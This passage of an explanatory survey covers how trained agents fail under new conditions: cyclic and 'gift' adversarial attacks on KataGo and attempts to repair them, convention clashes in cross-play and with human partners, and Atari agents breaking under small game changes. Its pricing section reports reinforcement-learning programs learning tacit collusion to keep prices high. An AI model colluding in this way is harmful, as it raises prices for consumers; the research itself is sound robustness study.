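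Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap. In a handicap game, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. A human professional given nine extra stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a closed program from Tencent.

These human wins are stronger evidence than the automated transfer rates. Pelrine could adapt the shape and timing of the ring to each opponent's moves, which the attacker's search could not do because it was predicting the wrong program's moves. The wins also show that the weakness does not depend on an exact sequence of moves, since a person can understand it as an idea and use it against programs whose networks nobody outside the company has examined.

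### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games, about one in 1,250, from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The change worked well against the original attacker, which a new KataGo network was beating in 94.1% of games by May 2023, even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's collection of results and game records.

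Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 V100 GPU-days against the improved networks. Its win rate recovered to 47% over 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and to 17.5% over 40 games at 100,000 visits. The winning strategy was still a ring, in a slightly different form.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three possible repairs more fully. They wanted a program that avoids game-losing blunders a human wouldn't make, takes a lot of computation to attack, and can use extra search to overcome any remaining weakness. None of the repairs met this standard.

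| Repair | New attacker | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
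| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Adding the positions was Wu's own repair, which by then had run for much longer. One new attacker, called "gift", exploits a weakness that does not involve a ring. Go has a rule against recreating an earlier board position, which keeps games from repeating endlessly. The attacker sets up a place where KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then needs to capture one back. The rule forbids that capture, so a group of the attacker's stones that should have died survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input marks every move the rule forbids.

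Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which built a larger, more oblong ring and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network.

Pelrine also tried to copy the new attacks by hand against the December 2023 network. *Positional adversarial training* reports that the gift attack worked for him only when KataGo used a single visit, and failed at 256 and 512 visits. With the first of the new cyclic attacks, he needed more than 20 attempts to win at 512 visits. With the larger ring, he won at 4,096 visits after only two failures. The repair had made some attacks much harder for a person to carry out, but a human expert could still beat a superhuman version of the program.

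For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and the attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until it stopped improving against that attacker. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. Each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it had trained with, and still defended against earlier attackers.

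Even so, the last attacker in the series won 42% of its games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits, after training with 26% as much computing as the victim. The researchers also trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions, using less than 5% as much computing as the victim. *Iterated adversarial training* describes how this attacker gets KataGo to connect its stones in "bamboo joints", pairs of stones with two empty spaces between them. An opponent normally cannot cut such a connection, because if they play in one space, KataGo can play in the other. But here the joints form part of a large ring, and the attacker threatens several cuts at once.

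The defence is not sound even when KataGo searches hard, since one attacker won 42% of its games against the defended network at 65,536 visits. The fresh attacker won only 4% against the same network at 4,096 visits, but its training had stalled.

Human players have little trouble with these variations, because the defence is the same whatever lies inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues conclude that KataGo's networks did not generalise smoothly between variations. The networks saw many games decided by the ring, yet apparently learned a collection of special cases. A similar failure occurred in Nim, though the ring should be easier to learn than parity, since amateurs pick it up after one explanation.

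The third repair addressed a possible cause of the vulnerability. All the Go programs known to be vulnerable probably used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to use local features to judge whether a group is safe, and that this method might fail for large groups. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a version designed for images, to play Go entirely through self-play.

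With 32,768 search visits per move, the Go program played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. An attacker adapted to it still won 78% of games when the program used twice as many visits. The original attacker, without adaptation, won only 2.5% of games, even though the program used just 512 visits.

Convolution therefore cannot be the whole cause. But the transformer was weaker than KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper one would learn to handle rings. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) argues that Go programs fail on rings because they do not understand the whole board. Tseng and colleagues report that a network combining convolution with a transformer did better than a purely convolutional one on a set of cyclic positions, but still misjudged some of them.

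Tseng and colleagues mainly suspect self-play, in which a program may settle on a way of judging groups of stones that works in every game against itself but fails on groups that form rings. This explanation fits the evidence, but no experiment has isolated it. Every program in these tests learned by self-play or a similar method, so there was no program trained differently to compare them with. Tseng and colleagues mention training against a league of varied opponents and regularised forms of self-play as alternatives, but they did not test either on Go.

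The repairs partly worked. KataGo could learn to resist any one fixed attacker quickly and with little computing, and a new attack usually took more computing or won less often than the original attack had against the unprotected KataGo. The main obstacle was finding enough attacks to train on. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so a faster way to find them could make the same defence considerably stronger.

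### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has changed since those tests. Its training site lists strong new networks from March and April 2026, and volunteers still generate self-play games for it. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an undated notice from a company that sells Go analysis, reports that KataGo now has transformer networks. Adding transformers is not alone a reason to assume the problem is gone, given the vision transformer's 78% loss rate.

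The site's updates do not mention cyclic attacks, and its strength ratings cannot show whether the weakness remains. The ratings come from games between KataGo networks, none of which plays to build a ring. If all the networks shared the weakness, their ratings could keep rising regardless. The attacks by Tseng and colleagues establish the weakness up to May 2024, but whether the 2026 networks still have it is an open question.

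Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo in a quite different way in July 2026. He received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, and won a three-game match in Seoul 2–1. The Korea Times reported that this was the first official series win by a human over KataGo under those conditions.

The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo could reportedly examine about 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, which is still far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level.

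Shin lost the first game on 17 July after a mistake in one corner wiped out his lead. Two days later, he opened with a long standard sequence that professionals have studied since DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, made it popular in 2016. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, the sequence settled about a quarter of the board in 53 moves. This left KataGo less room to create complications. Shin had planned to avoid fighting, but in the middle of the game he cut KataGo's large central group in two and won the battle that followed. He won that game by 4.5 points. In the third, he built solid territory from the start and won by 11.5 points.

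Shin played Go well enough to keep most of a large head start, and none of these accounts describes a cyclic attack or any other trick. He said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with a two-stone handicap. Before the match, he had never beaten a program of similar strength in practice, even with the same handicap.

The match and Pelrine's games together show how far worst-case performance can fall below average strength. The best player in the world needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo by ordinary means, whereas Pelrine gave it a nine-stone head start and still won with the ring. The versions of KataGo and the time limits differed, but those differences are small compared with a gap of eleven stones.

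Shin also remarked that KataGo does not take desperate risks even when it is behind. A human who replies less well than the program would may be a milder kind of unfamiliar opponent. A program whose search assumes that its opponent will play as well as it does has little reason to set traps, though a trap may be the best way to catch up with a human after starting 18 points down. The match was too short to test this idea.

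### Is a purpose-trained attacker a fair test?

Another way to test a program is to let the public play against it. OpenAI did this in 2019 with OpenAI Five, a system trained by self-play for the team video game *Dota 2*. That April, the system beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none under rules that allowed only some of the game's characters. OpenAI then opened it to online players for several days and reported that it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games.

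That is impressive evidence of strength against people who wanted to beat it, though some of them found ways to. But most teams had only a few games in which to learn, and an average win rate gives a careless challenge the same weight as a well-prepared one. KataGo had been in public use for much longer. Wang and colleagues point out that enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and the researchers know of nobody who exploited either weakness before they did.

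One could object to this method on the grounds that a weakness may hardly matter if years of use by serious players did not expose it. The attacker could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo, consult its network at will, and use thousands of processor-days to search for a single flaw. Most opponents have none of these advantages. Some strategy that beats KataGo was also bound to exist, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because perfect play in Go is out of reach.

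The argument is right that KataGo's 97% loss rate against this attacker doesn't measure how it will do against a club player. Gleave and colleagues' results support this, since most of their victims coped well with random and limp opponents, whose behaviour was strange but not chosen to hurt them.

The difficulty of finding the attack is not a very convincing reason to dismiss the weakness, because it falls on whoever finds the attack first. Pelrine needed only the game records to learn it, and the players who later beat FineArt did not need access to its network. Assuming that the victim does not change during the attack is also realistic, since released policies usually have fixed weights. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could keep updating while under attack, which would remove one of the attacker's advantages, but they did not test this defence.

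How much the result matters therefore depends on whether anyone has a reason to look for the flaw. A student who uses KataGo to review games can ignore it, but a company that runs a trading program cannot safely ignore the possibility of a similar flaw, because its competitors have the resources to search for one and would profit each time they exploited it. Wang and colleagues caution that Go may be an unusually vulnerable case, and their results don't show how many trading programs have a comparable weakness. They show that a long record of wins is poor evidence that a program has no such weakness if its opponents were not looking for one.

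## What happens when a partner follows different habits?

An agent can also fail with a partner that shares its goal. Like the drivers at the single-lane bridge, two agents can each be good at a game and still do badly together because they trained with partners that followed different conventions. A convention is an arbitrary habit that works only if both players share it.

Researchers measure this with cross-play. They train several pairs of agents separately, then swap the partners. If J is the expected score of a team, the cross-play score of pairs A and B is

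cross-play(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

where A₁ is the first player of pair A and B₂ is the second player of pair B. Agents that score badly even with their own partners may simply be poor players. If they score well in self-play and badly in cross-play, lack of skill is a much less likely explanation, and incompatible conventions are the main suspect.

The two causes can also combine. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that a new partner changes the situations an agent faces, so one misread signal can lead it into positions where it plays badly.

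### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest example. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they earn its payoff; otherwise they earn nothing. Nine levers pay 1.0 and the tenth pays 0.9.

Two agents that train together will settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1.0 every time. But the nine are equivalent, so another pair may well settle on a different one. If agents from separate pairs meet, they match with probability 1/9 and earn 0.11 on average. If both had chosen the odd lever, they would have earned 0.9. Ordinary self-play does not lead agents to that choice, because it earns slightly less for two agents that train together.

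Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, finds it by using the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a way of relabelling the situations and actions that leaves the game unchanged. Any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the odd lever is not, because the payoffs differ. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), while Other-Play maximises

average over all symmetries φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

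where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. In practice, each agent gets its own random relabelling at the start of every training game. If the policy favours the third lever, the partner's "third lever" could now be any of the nine, and the pair earns 0.11 on average. The odd lever keeps its place under every relabelling, so a policy that chooses it earns 0.9.

In 30 training runs of each method, the self-play agents scored 1.0 with their own partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. The Other-Play agents scored 0.9 with both kinds of partner. The game is very simple and the self-play agents understood it fully, so they failed only because their conventions differed.

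Hu and colleagues also prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, a second designer can do no better than to use it too. The proof assumes that the designers share no labels for the levers, but people usually do share such labels. Given ten levers in a row, two people might both choose the leftmost, and an Other-Play agent would earn nothing with either of them. Economists call such an obvious choice a focal point.

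Avoiding arbitrary conventions can also lower a team's score. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) discusses a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The team gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 3 points to show Bob the animal. Either player can also end the game for 1 point.

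A pair scores 10 if both players take "on" to mean cat, or if both take it to mean dog. When a player from a pair that uses one code is matched with a player from a pair that uses the other, they score −10. Showing the animal scores 7 with any sensible partner, so the team gives up 3 points to avoid needing a code. If showing the animal took away 8 points, it would score only 2, and a designer who expected familiar partners would have good reason to prefer the code.

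### Private codes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They try to build five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players have a limited supply of hints, which they use to tell a partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. The game ends after three wrongly played cards. Because hints are scarce, good players give them extra meanings, and agents that train together can invent almost any meaning.

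Hu and colleagues tested the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest reinforcement learning method for the game. They trained 12 agents with each version of the method, using four network designs with three random seeds each, and had each pair play 10,000 games.

| Two-player training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
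| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents in the first row were nearly perfect with their training partners but almost useless with each other. For example, one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play shuffles the card colours separately for each agent, which prevents players from giving a particular colour a private meaning. Card prediction, an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each card is playable, also raised cross-play scores, probably because it encourages agents to rely on what a hint literally reveals.

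Agents can still develop private codes when colours are shuffled. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works after shuffling because the rule treats all colours alike. Agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but agents with more complicated networks developed different strategies. The problem was worse with three players. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents averaged 23.98 in self-play, 17.36 when three separately trained agents played together, and 12.18 in teams with Clone Bot, an agent trained to imitate human players.

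Forkel and colleagues have since found that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method, can do much better with one setting changed. PPO usually includes a small bonus for policy entropy. They increased the weight on this bonus, then had the trained agents always take their most probable action.

| Players | Self-play, low bonus | Cross-play, low bonus | Self-play, high bonus | Cross-play, high bonus |
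|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The low bonus had a weight of 0.01 and the high bonus 0.05, or 0.08 with five players. Each score comes from only four or five training runs, but the differences in cross-play are far larger than the reported errors. With four players, the low-bonus agents did slightly better than the high-bonus agents in their own teams but lost almost every point when they changed teams, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain the loss.

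Agents without memory, which could see only the latest observation, needed a much higher bonus to become compatible than agents that remembered earlier moves. Forkel and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory has to pack more information into each signal, so it depends on a very specialised code.

The same change did not work in Yokai, another cooperative game that requires players to share hidden information. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores closed only when the bonus was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well. Agents that play badly can also have a small gap, so a small gap is a good sign only if both scores are high.

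Cross-play between random seeds may be too easy a test, since all the agents come from the same code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) imitated the differences expected between independent teams of programmers. They wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, varying details such as network size, starting weights and learning-rate schedule, and trained eight agents with each. They discarded 11 versions whose agents scored below 5 in self-play, to avoid mistaking poor players for incompatible ones.

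In cross-play, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions, a difference well within the margin of error. This supports the usual practice of comparing seeds, at least for Other-Play in this one game. But all 22 versions came from the same researchers, and programmers working separately might interpret a method's description in ways these versions do not cover.

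### Hanabi with human partners

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order and without being told anything about either agent. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, so an unusually hard deck affected both agents' results.

The teams averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better than the self-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks, worse on three and equally well on two.

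The self-play agent in this test had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed. It was fairly compatible with those agents but did badly with people. Cross-play among similar agents can reveal that an agent relies on private conventions, but a good score does not show that humans will understand it.

The human results are harder to interpret than the cross-play table, because the participants made mistakes and nobody measured how they scored with each other. Their mistakes alone cannot explain the 6.6-point gap between the agents, since both agents played with the same people. Two agents with nearly equal self-play scores can evidently differ a lot in how well they play with people.

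### Cooking with people

Human error complicates matters more when every player has to move quickly. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, designed an experiment to separate the effects of human error from those of incompatibility. They built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, then plate and serve the soup for 20 points. The five kitchen layouts require different kinds of cooperation. In one, neither cook can reach everything needed to serve a soup alone.

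The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and divided them into two sets. For each set, they trained a network to imitate the players. They used one imitator as a training partner for an agent and reserved the other as a stand-in for an unfamiliar human.

Agents trained by self-play scored very well with themselves and much worse with the stand-in. The stand-in's clumsiness alone could have caused this drop, because any team serves fewer soups when one cook is slow. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained another agent directly with the stand-in, to estimate how much a well-matched partner could achieve with it. The self-play agents scored far below that agent with the same stand-in, so the stand-in's mistakes could not explain the difference.

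A similar problem affected a planning program that calculated nearly optimal joint plans for both cooks in two of the kitchens and updated them after every step. It planned as if its partner would also move optimally, and its score dropped sharply with the slower stand-in. It did much better when it had an exact model of the stand-in. An inexact model could be worse than none, because the planner and the stand-in sometimes got stuck repeating the same movements.

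Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent that had trained with a human imitator did better than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulations. The researchers suspect that people narrowed the gap by learning how the self-play agents behaved and working around them. In one cramped kitchen, an agent kept taking the same route to the serving counter even if someone was in the way, and people learned to stay clear.

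A more damaging habit appeared in a ring-shaped kitchen, where the self-play agents usually relied on everyone moving in one direction for a given part of the job. When a person went the other way, the agent kept colliding with them until they gave way. This is a conflict of conventions, since either direction works if both cooks use it.

In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one. When a person filled the bottom pot, the agent waited by the top pot, where no soup was cooking. Using one pot worked perfectly in training, but it meant the agents never learned to use the other, so convention and skill are hard to separate here.

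Imitators behave more randomly than self-play agents, so Carroll and colleagues also consider whether the agent trained with an imitator succeeded because it encountered more situations, rather than because its partner resembled a person. They doubt this because agents trained with a population of partners had the same difficulties as self-play agents, and so did the planner, which can plan from any position. But they do not rule it out, and later researchers have tried to replace human data with more varied partners.

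People in the same kitchen don't all follow one convention either. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a study with 25 users in the ring-shaped kitchen. Of 5,000 situations that the agent encountered while working with them, 2,349 matched a specific convention with a probability above 50%. No single convention was that likely in the rest, which suggests that an agent often has little evidence about its partner's habits.

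A partner may also differ in goals, not just in skill or convention. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes in a version of the game that has both. An agent trained with a population of partners added onions to the person's soups, which made the soups worthless. All its training partners had been trying to maximise the game's score, so it had never trained with one who preferred a lower-scoring recipe.

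### Adapting as a skill

Human players often solve a clash of conventions by noticing it. Ni and colleagues use a signalling game to show how much this can help. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob can then guess the number or pass. A correct guess earns the team a point, a wrong guess loses one, and a pass scores zero. After each round, Bob learns the true number.

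Each pair that trains together develops its own code. There are 24 ways to match four numbers to four signals, and on average a randomly chosen code agrees with Bob's on one of the four numbers. If Bob keeps using his own code with a new Alice, he can expect to lose half a point a round, or 8 points over the game. But if he passes the first time he sees each signal and remembers the answer, he passes only about four times and earns about 12 points, even though his original code is just as wrong.

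Agents trained by self-play have no reason to learn this second way of playing, because their partner always uses the code they expect. The same problem appears even when agents have nothing hidden to communicate. Jha and colleagues placed two agents on a grid with two goal squares, one above them and one below, and rewarded them for occupying different squares. Each agent could see the other's movements, so it only needed to go up if its partner went down, and down if its partner went up. Self-play agents still did badly with unfamiliar partners, because each had learned to go to a fixed square.

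The agents clearly had incompatible conventions, but they also hadn't learned to respond to what they saw. This weakness doesn't show up in self-play scores, because responding to what they see adds nothing to the score when the partner is always the same.

Training with many partners gives an agent a reason to learn to adapt to each one, but it may find an easier solution. In Ni and colleagues' signalling game, a single agent trained with a growing pool of partners tended towards one compromise policy that did moderately well with all of them. It performed worse than a system that first identified the partner's type and then chose a policy trained for that type.

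### Laser Tag and Diplomacy

Private habits also form in games where the players' interests differ. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, called the effect joint policy correlation. They trained pairs of agents in several separate runs, then matched every first player with every second player and arranged the scores in a grid. The scores on the diagonal belong to agents from the same run, and the rest belong to strangers. The measure of the effect is

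proportional loss = (diagonal average − off-diagonal average) / diagonal average

By the same formula, the SAD agents in Hanabi lost 89% of their score. In Laser Tag, where agents move around a small map and score by hitting each other with a beam, agents lost 34.2% on the simplest map when they played an opponent from another training run. Every run used the same training method, so these opponents were no less skilled on average than the ones the agents had trained with. The agents had overfitted to their training opponents, even though they had no shared score.

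The board game Diplomacy shows the effect on a larger scale. Seven players compete for control of Europe, all moving at once, and each needs some cooperation from others to get far. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to infer one another's intentions from their moves. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA without any human games. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player, zero-sum version. In the full game, the researchers found that DORA's strategy was incompatible with agents that had started by imitating people.

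Given the two-player result, a general lack of ability probably isn't the explanation. But with seven players, an equilibrium policy loses the guarantee it has with two, and a player who follows the wrong customs for whom to support and when to attack may end up without allies. The evidence is less direct than in the lever game, because the full game is much harder than the two-player version and DORA may also have played it less well.

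Bakhtin and colleagues' remedy, in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), was to keep the agent's policy close to human play. They first trained a policy τ to imitate people, then penalised the agent for moving away from it. For a fixed set of estimated values Q, the resulting policy is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

where λ controls the strength of the penalty. Suppose that people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, and the agent estimates that B is worth one point more. With λ = 10, it chooses B about 11% of the time, almost as people do. With λ = 1 the figure is 23%, and with λ = 0.2 it is 94%. The agent can therefore depart from human habits if the expected benefit is large, but it has no reason to invent new ones when several moves are about equally good.

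Two agents trained this way played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Both averaged a higher score than every other participant who played more than two games. Unlike Other-Play, this method needs records of how people play, and it prepares the agent for the customs in those records. Playing with a group that has different customs would be another change from the conditions the agent was trained for.

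### Pricing programs that meet new rivals

When firms in a market fail to coordinate their prices, everyone except the firms can benefit. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple reinforcement learning programs in a simulated market can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. If one program cuts its price, the other punishes it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually return to the high price.

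Pricing programs in simulations usually learn together for a very long time. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn tested whether the programs' behaviour carries over from training to a market with other rivals. Collusion consistently broke down, and prices returned to the equilibrium for firms that consider only the current round.

The programs had most likely learned incompatible conventions, since the same programs had colluded successfully with their training partners. A punishment works only if the rival can recognise it and has learned how to end it. Suppose one program has learned to raise its price in two steps after a price war, while its new rival has learned to respond to a single jump. The rival could treat the first step as another price cut and restart the punishment.

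This result makes collusion in joint training weaker evidence that programs would collude in a real market. Programs that keep learning after release might still collude, because they could develop new habits with each rival. Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that restricting the programs' strategies could make collusion survive a change of rival, because the programs had less room to overfit to one partner. They conclude that competition authorities should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their pricing algorithms.

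## What happens when the rules or the surroundings change?

A policy can also fail when the game changes, even if it meets no new opponent or partner. In Atari's *Pong*, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the paddle controlled by the game follows the ball up and down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) made that paddle stand still whenever the ball was moving towards the trained agent. If anything, this made the game easier, but agents that had been winning by about 18 points now lost by about 15. The paddle follows a fixed script, so this counts as a change in the game's dynamics rather than a new player.

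### Simplified Atari games

Blüml and colleagues collected more than 200 such changes to 33 Atari games in a software package called HackAtari. The games' source code is not public, so the researchers altered the console's memory while a game was running. To freeze the paddle in *Pong*, for instance, they kept overwriting its position with the previous one. Other changes recolour objects, move them slightly or remove enemies. Most of the changes should make the game easier for a person or leave it about as hard.

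The researchers tested agents on 17 of the games and made one to four changes to each. Most agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, and none had trained on the changed version. The table gives the scores of three algorithms before and after a change. DQN, which dates from 2015, learns to estimate the return from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. IMPALA gathers experience from many copies of a game at once and uses a more complex network than the others.

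| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*: opponent's paddle stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| *Boxing*: the agent's boxer turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| *Kangaroo*: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| *Frostbite*: ice floes line up and stop moving | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| *Space Invaders*: shields move three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
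| *Star Gunner*: no mountains | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

The effect of a change depends heavily on the algorithm. Moving the shields in *Space Invaders* by one pixel cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314 but barely affected PPO's.

Because games award points on different scales, the researchers measured each agent's advantage over random play and calculated how much of it survived:

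change = [(new score − random score in new game) − (old score − random score in old game)] / |old score − random score in old game|

A change of −100% means the agent does no better than a player who presses buttons at random. Every algorithm got worse over the full set of changes. IMPALA still averaged above the level of expert humans, but it lost more than half its advantage in 10 of the 15 games the researchers also tested on people. The other standard algorithms lost even more.

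About 130 people, not recruited for skill at video games, took part in that comparison. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for another 15, then played a changed version for 15 minutes. People did much better on the changed version in 11 games and somewhat better in two. They did slightly worse in *Bank Heist*, where the change added police cars that chased them constantly, and clearly worse in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the maze had a new layout. Tiredness may explain part of the *Ms. Pac-Man* result, since most players' scores were already falling before the maze changed. The agents did far worse than people in the new maze. PPO's score fell from 7,225 points to 357.

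### What an easier game reveals

Earlier researchers had mostly tested agents on harder versions of games. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling showed in 2018 that DQN agents coped badly with more complex versions of their training games. Such results are hard to interpret, because a player who understands a game may also score less when it gets harder. But if people find a changed version no harder, the agent's lower score must come from how it learned to play.

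The researchers can explain the failure in *Pong*. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so reliably that an agent can infer the ball's height from the paddle's position. This shortcut works in every training game but fails as soon as the paddle stops. The agent's normal play doesn't reveal the shortcut, and neither do the usual diagnostic images, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect the agent's choice. They highlight the ball and both paddles, so an observer would think the agent was tracking the ball.

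This kind of shortcut does not explain every result in the table. When a boxer changes colour, for example, the network may simply fail to recognise it. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive the positions or outlines of objects instead of the raw picture. One of these agents scored 96 in *Boxing* both before and after the colour change, but fell to −65 when the two boxers swapped positions. Agents that use decision trees over the objects' properties held up best, losing less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games.

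The scores in *Kangaroo* must be interpreted carefully for a different reason. The player earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching a baby kangaroo at the top of the screen. Removing the monkeys also removes the points for punching them, so some drop in score is unavoidable. But the agents hardly ever scored at all, even though the route to the baby was now completely safe. They had learned to score by punching monkeys, which was no longer possible.

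The comparison with people also favours the people somewhat. The researchers chose the 15 changes from those that had hurt most agents, so the typical change would show a smaller gap. The participants could learn during their 15 minutes with the new version, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. The participants were also beginners who had played for only half an hour, so some of their improvement may be ordinary practice. This makes the size of the human advantage uncertain, but it doesn't explain why an agent with 200 million frames of experience scores nothing in a game with no enemies.

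### Changing one thing at a time

Atari games differ too much to show which kind of change harms performance most. Wibowo and colleagues used a much simpler world, a grid of 30 by 30 squares. The agent sees only its immediate surroundings and must reach a target while avoiding ten obstacles. They trained agents with DQN, PPO and A2C, an older relative of PPO. After 250 episodes they changed one part of the world and let the agents keep learning for another 150 episodes.

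The percentages in the table are average success rates after the change. The second figure is the researchers' adaptation score, which runs from 0 to 1 and also accounts for how quickly an agent recovers and how well it performs at the end.

| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate before any change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| The agent's view shifts by one square in both directions | 44%, 0.53 | 56%, 0.58 | 76%, 0.73 |
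| Obstacles start to move | 80%, 0.84 | 59%, 0.45 | 46%, 0.39 |
| The agent starts on the right instead of at the bottom | 55%, 0.45 | 72%, 0.72 | 59%, 0.57 |
| The network's outputs become coarser through rounding | 87%, 0.76 | 82%, 0.74 | 81%, 0.78 |
| Rewards have new values | 75%, 0.66 | 63%, 0.61 | 68%, 0.54 |

Moving obstacles hurt PPO most on both average success rate and adaptation score, but DQN recovered from them better than from any other change. The shifted view reduced average success most for DQN and A2C. DQN's adaptation score was lowest with the new starting position, while A2C's was lowest with moving obstacles. Rounding reduced average success least for all three algorithms.

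Each figure is an average of only five runs, and several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The success rates are moving averages over 50 episodes, so a single failure right after the change lowers them by at most two percentage points. The experiment therefore measures recovery well but barely captures the initial drop in performance.

The last row may not reflect a failure to adapt. Under the new rewards, each move subtracts 0.1 and reaching the target adds 1, so a route of more than ten moves gives a negative total. If standing still has no penalty, an agent that stops trying to reach a target that far away is responding correctly to the new rewards.

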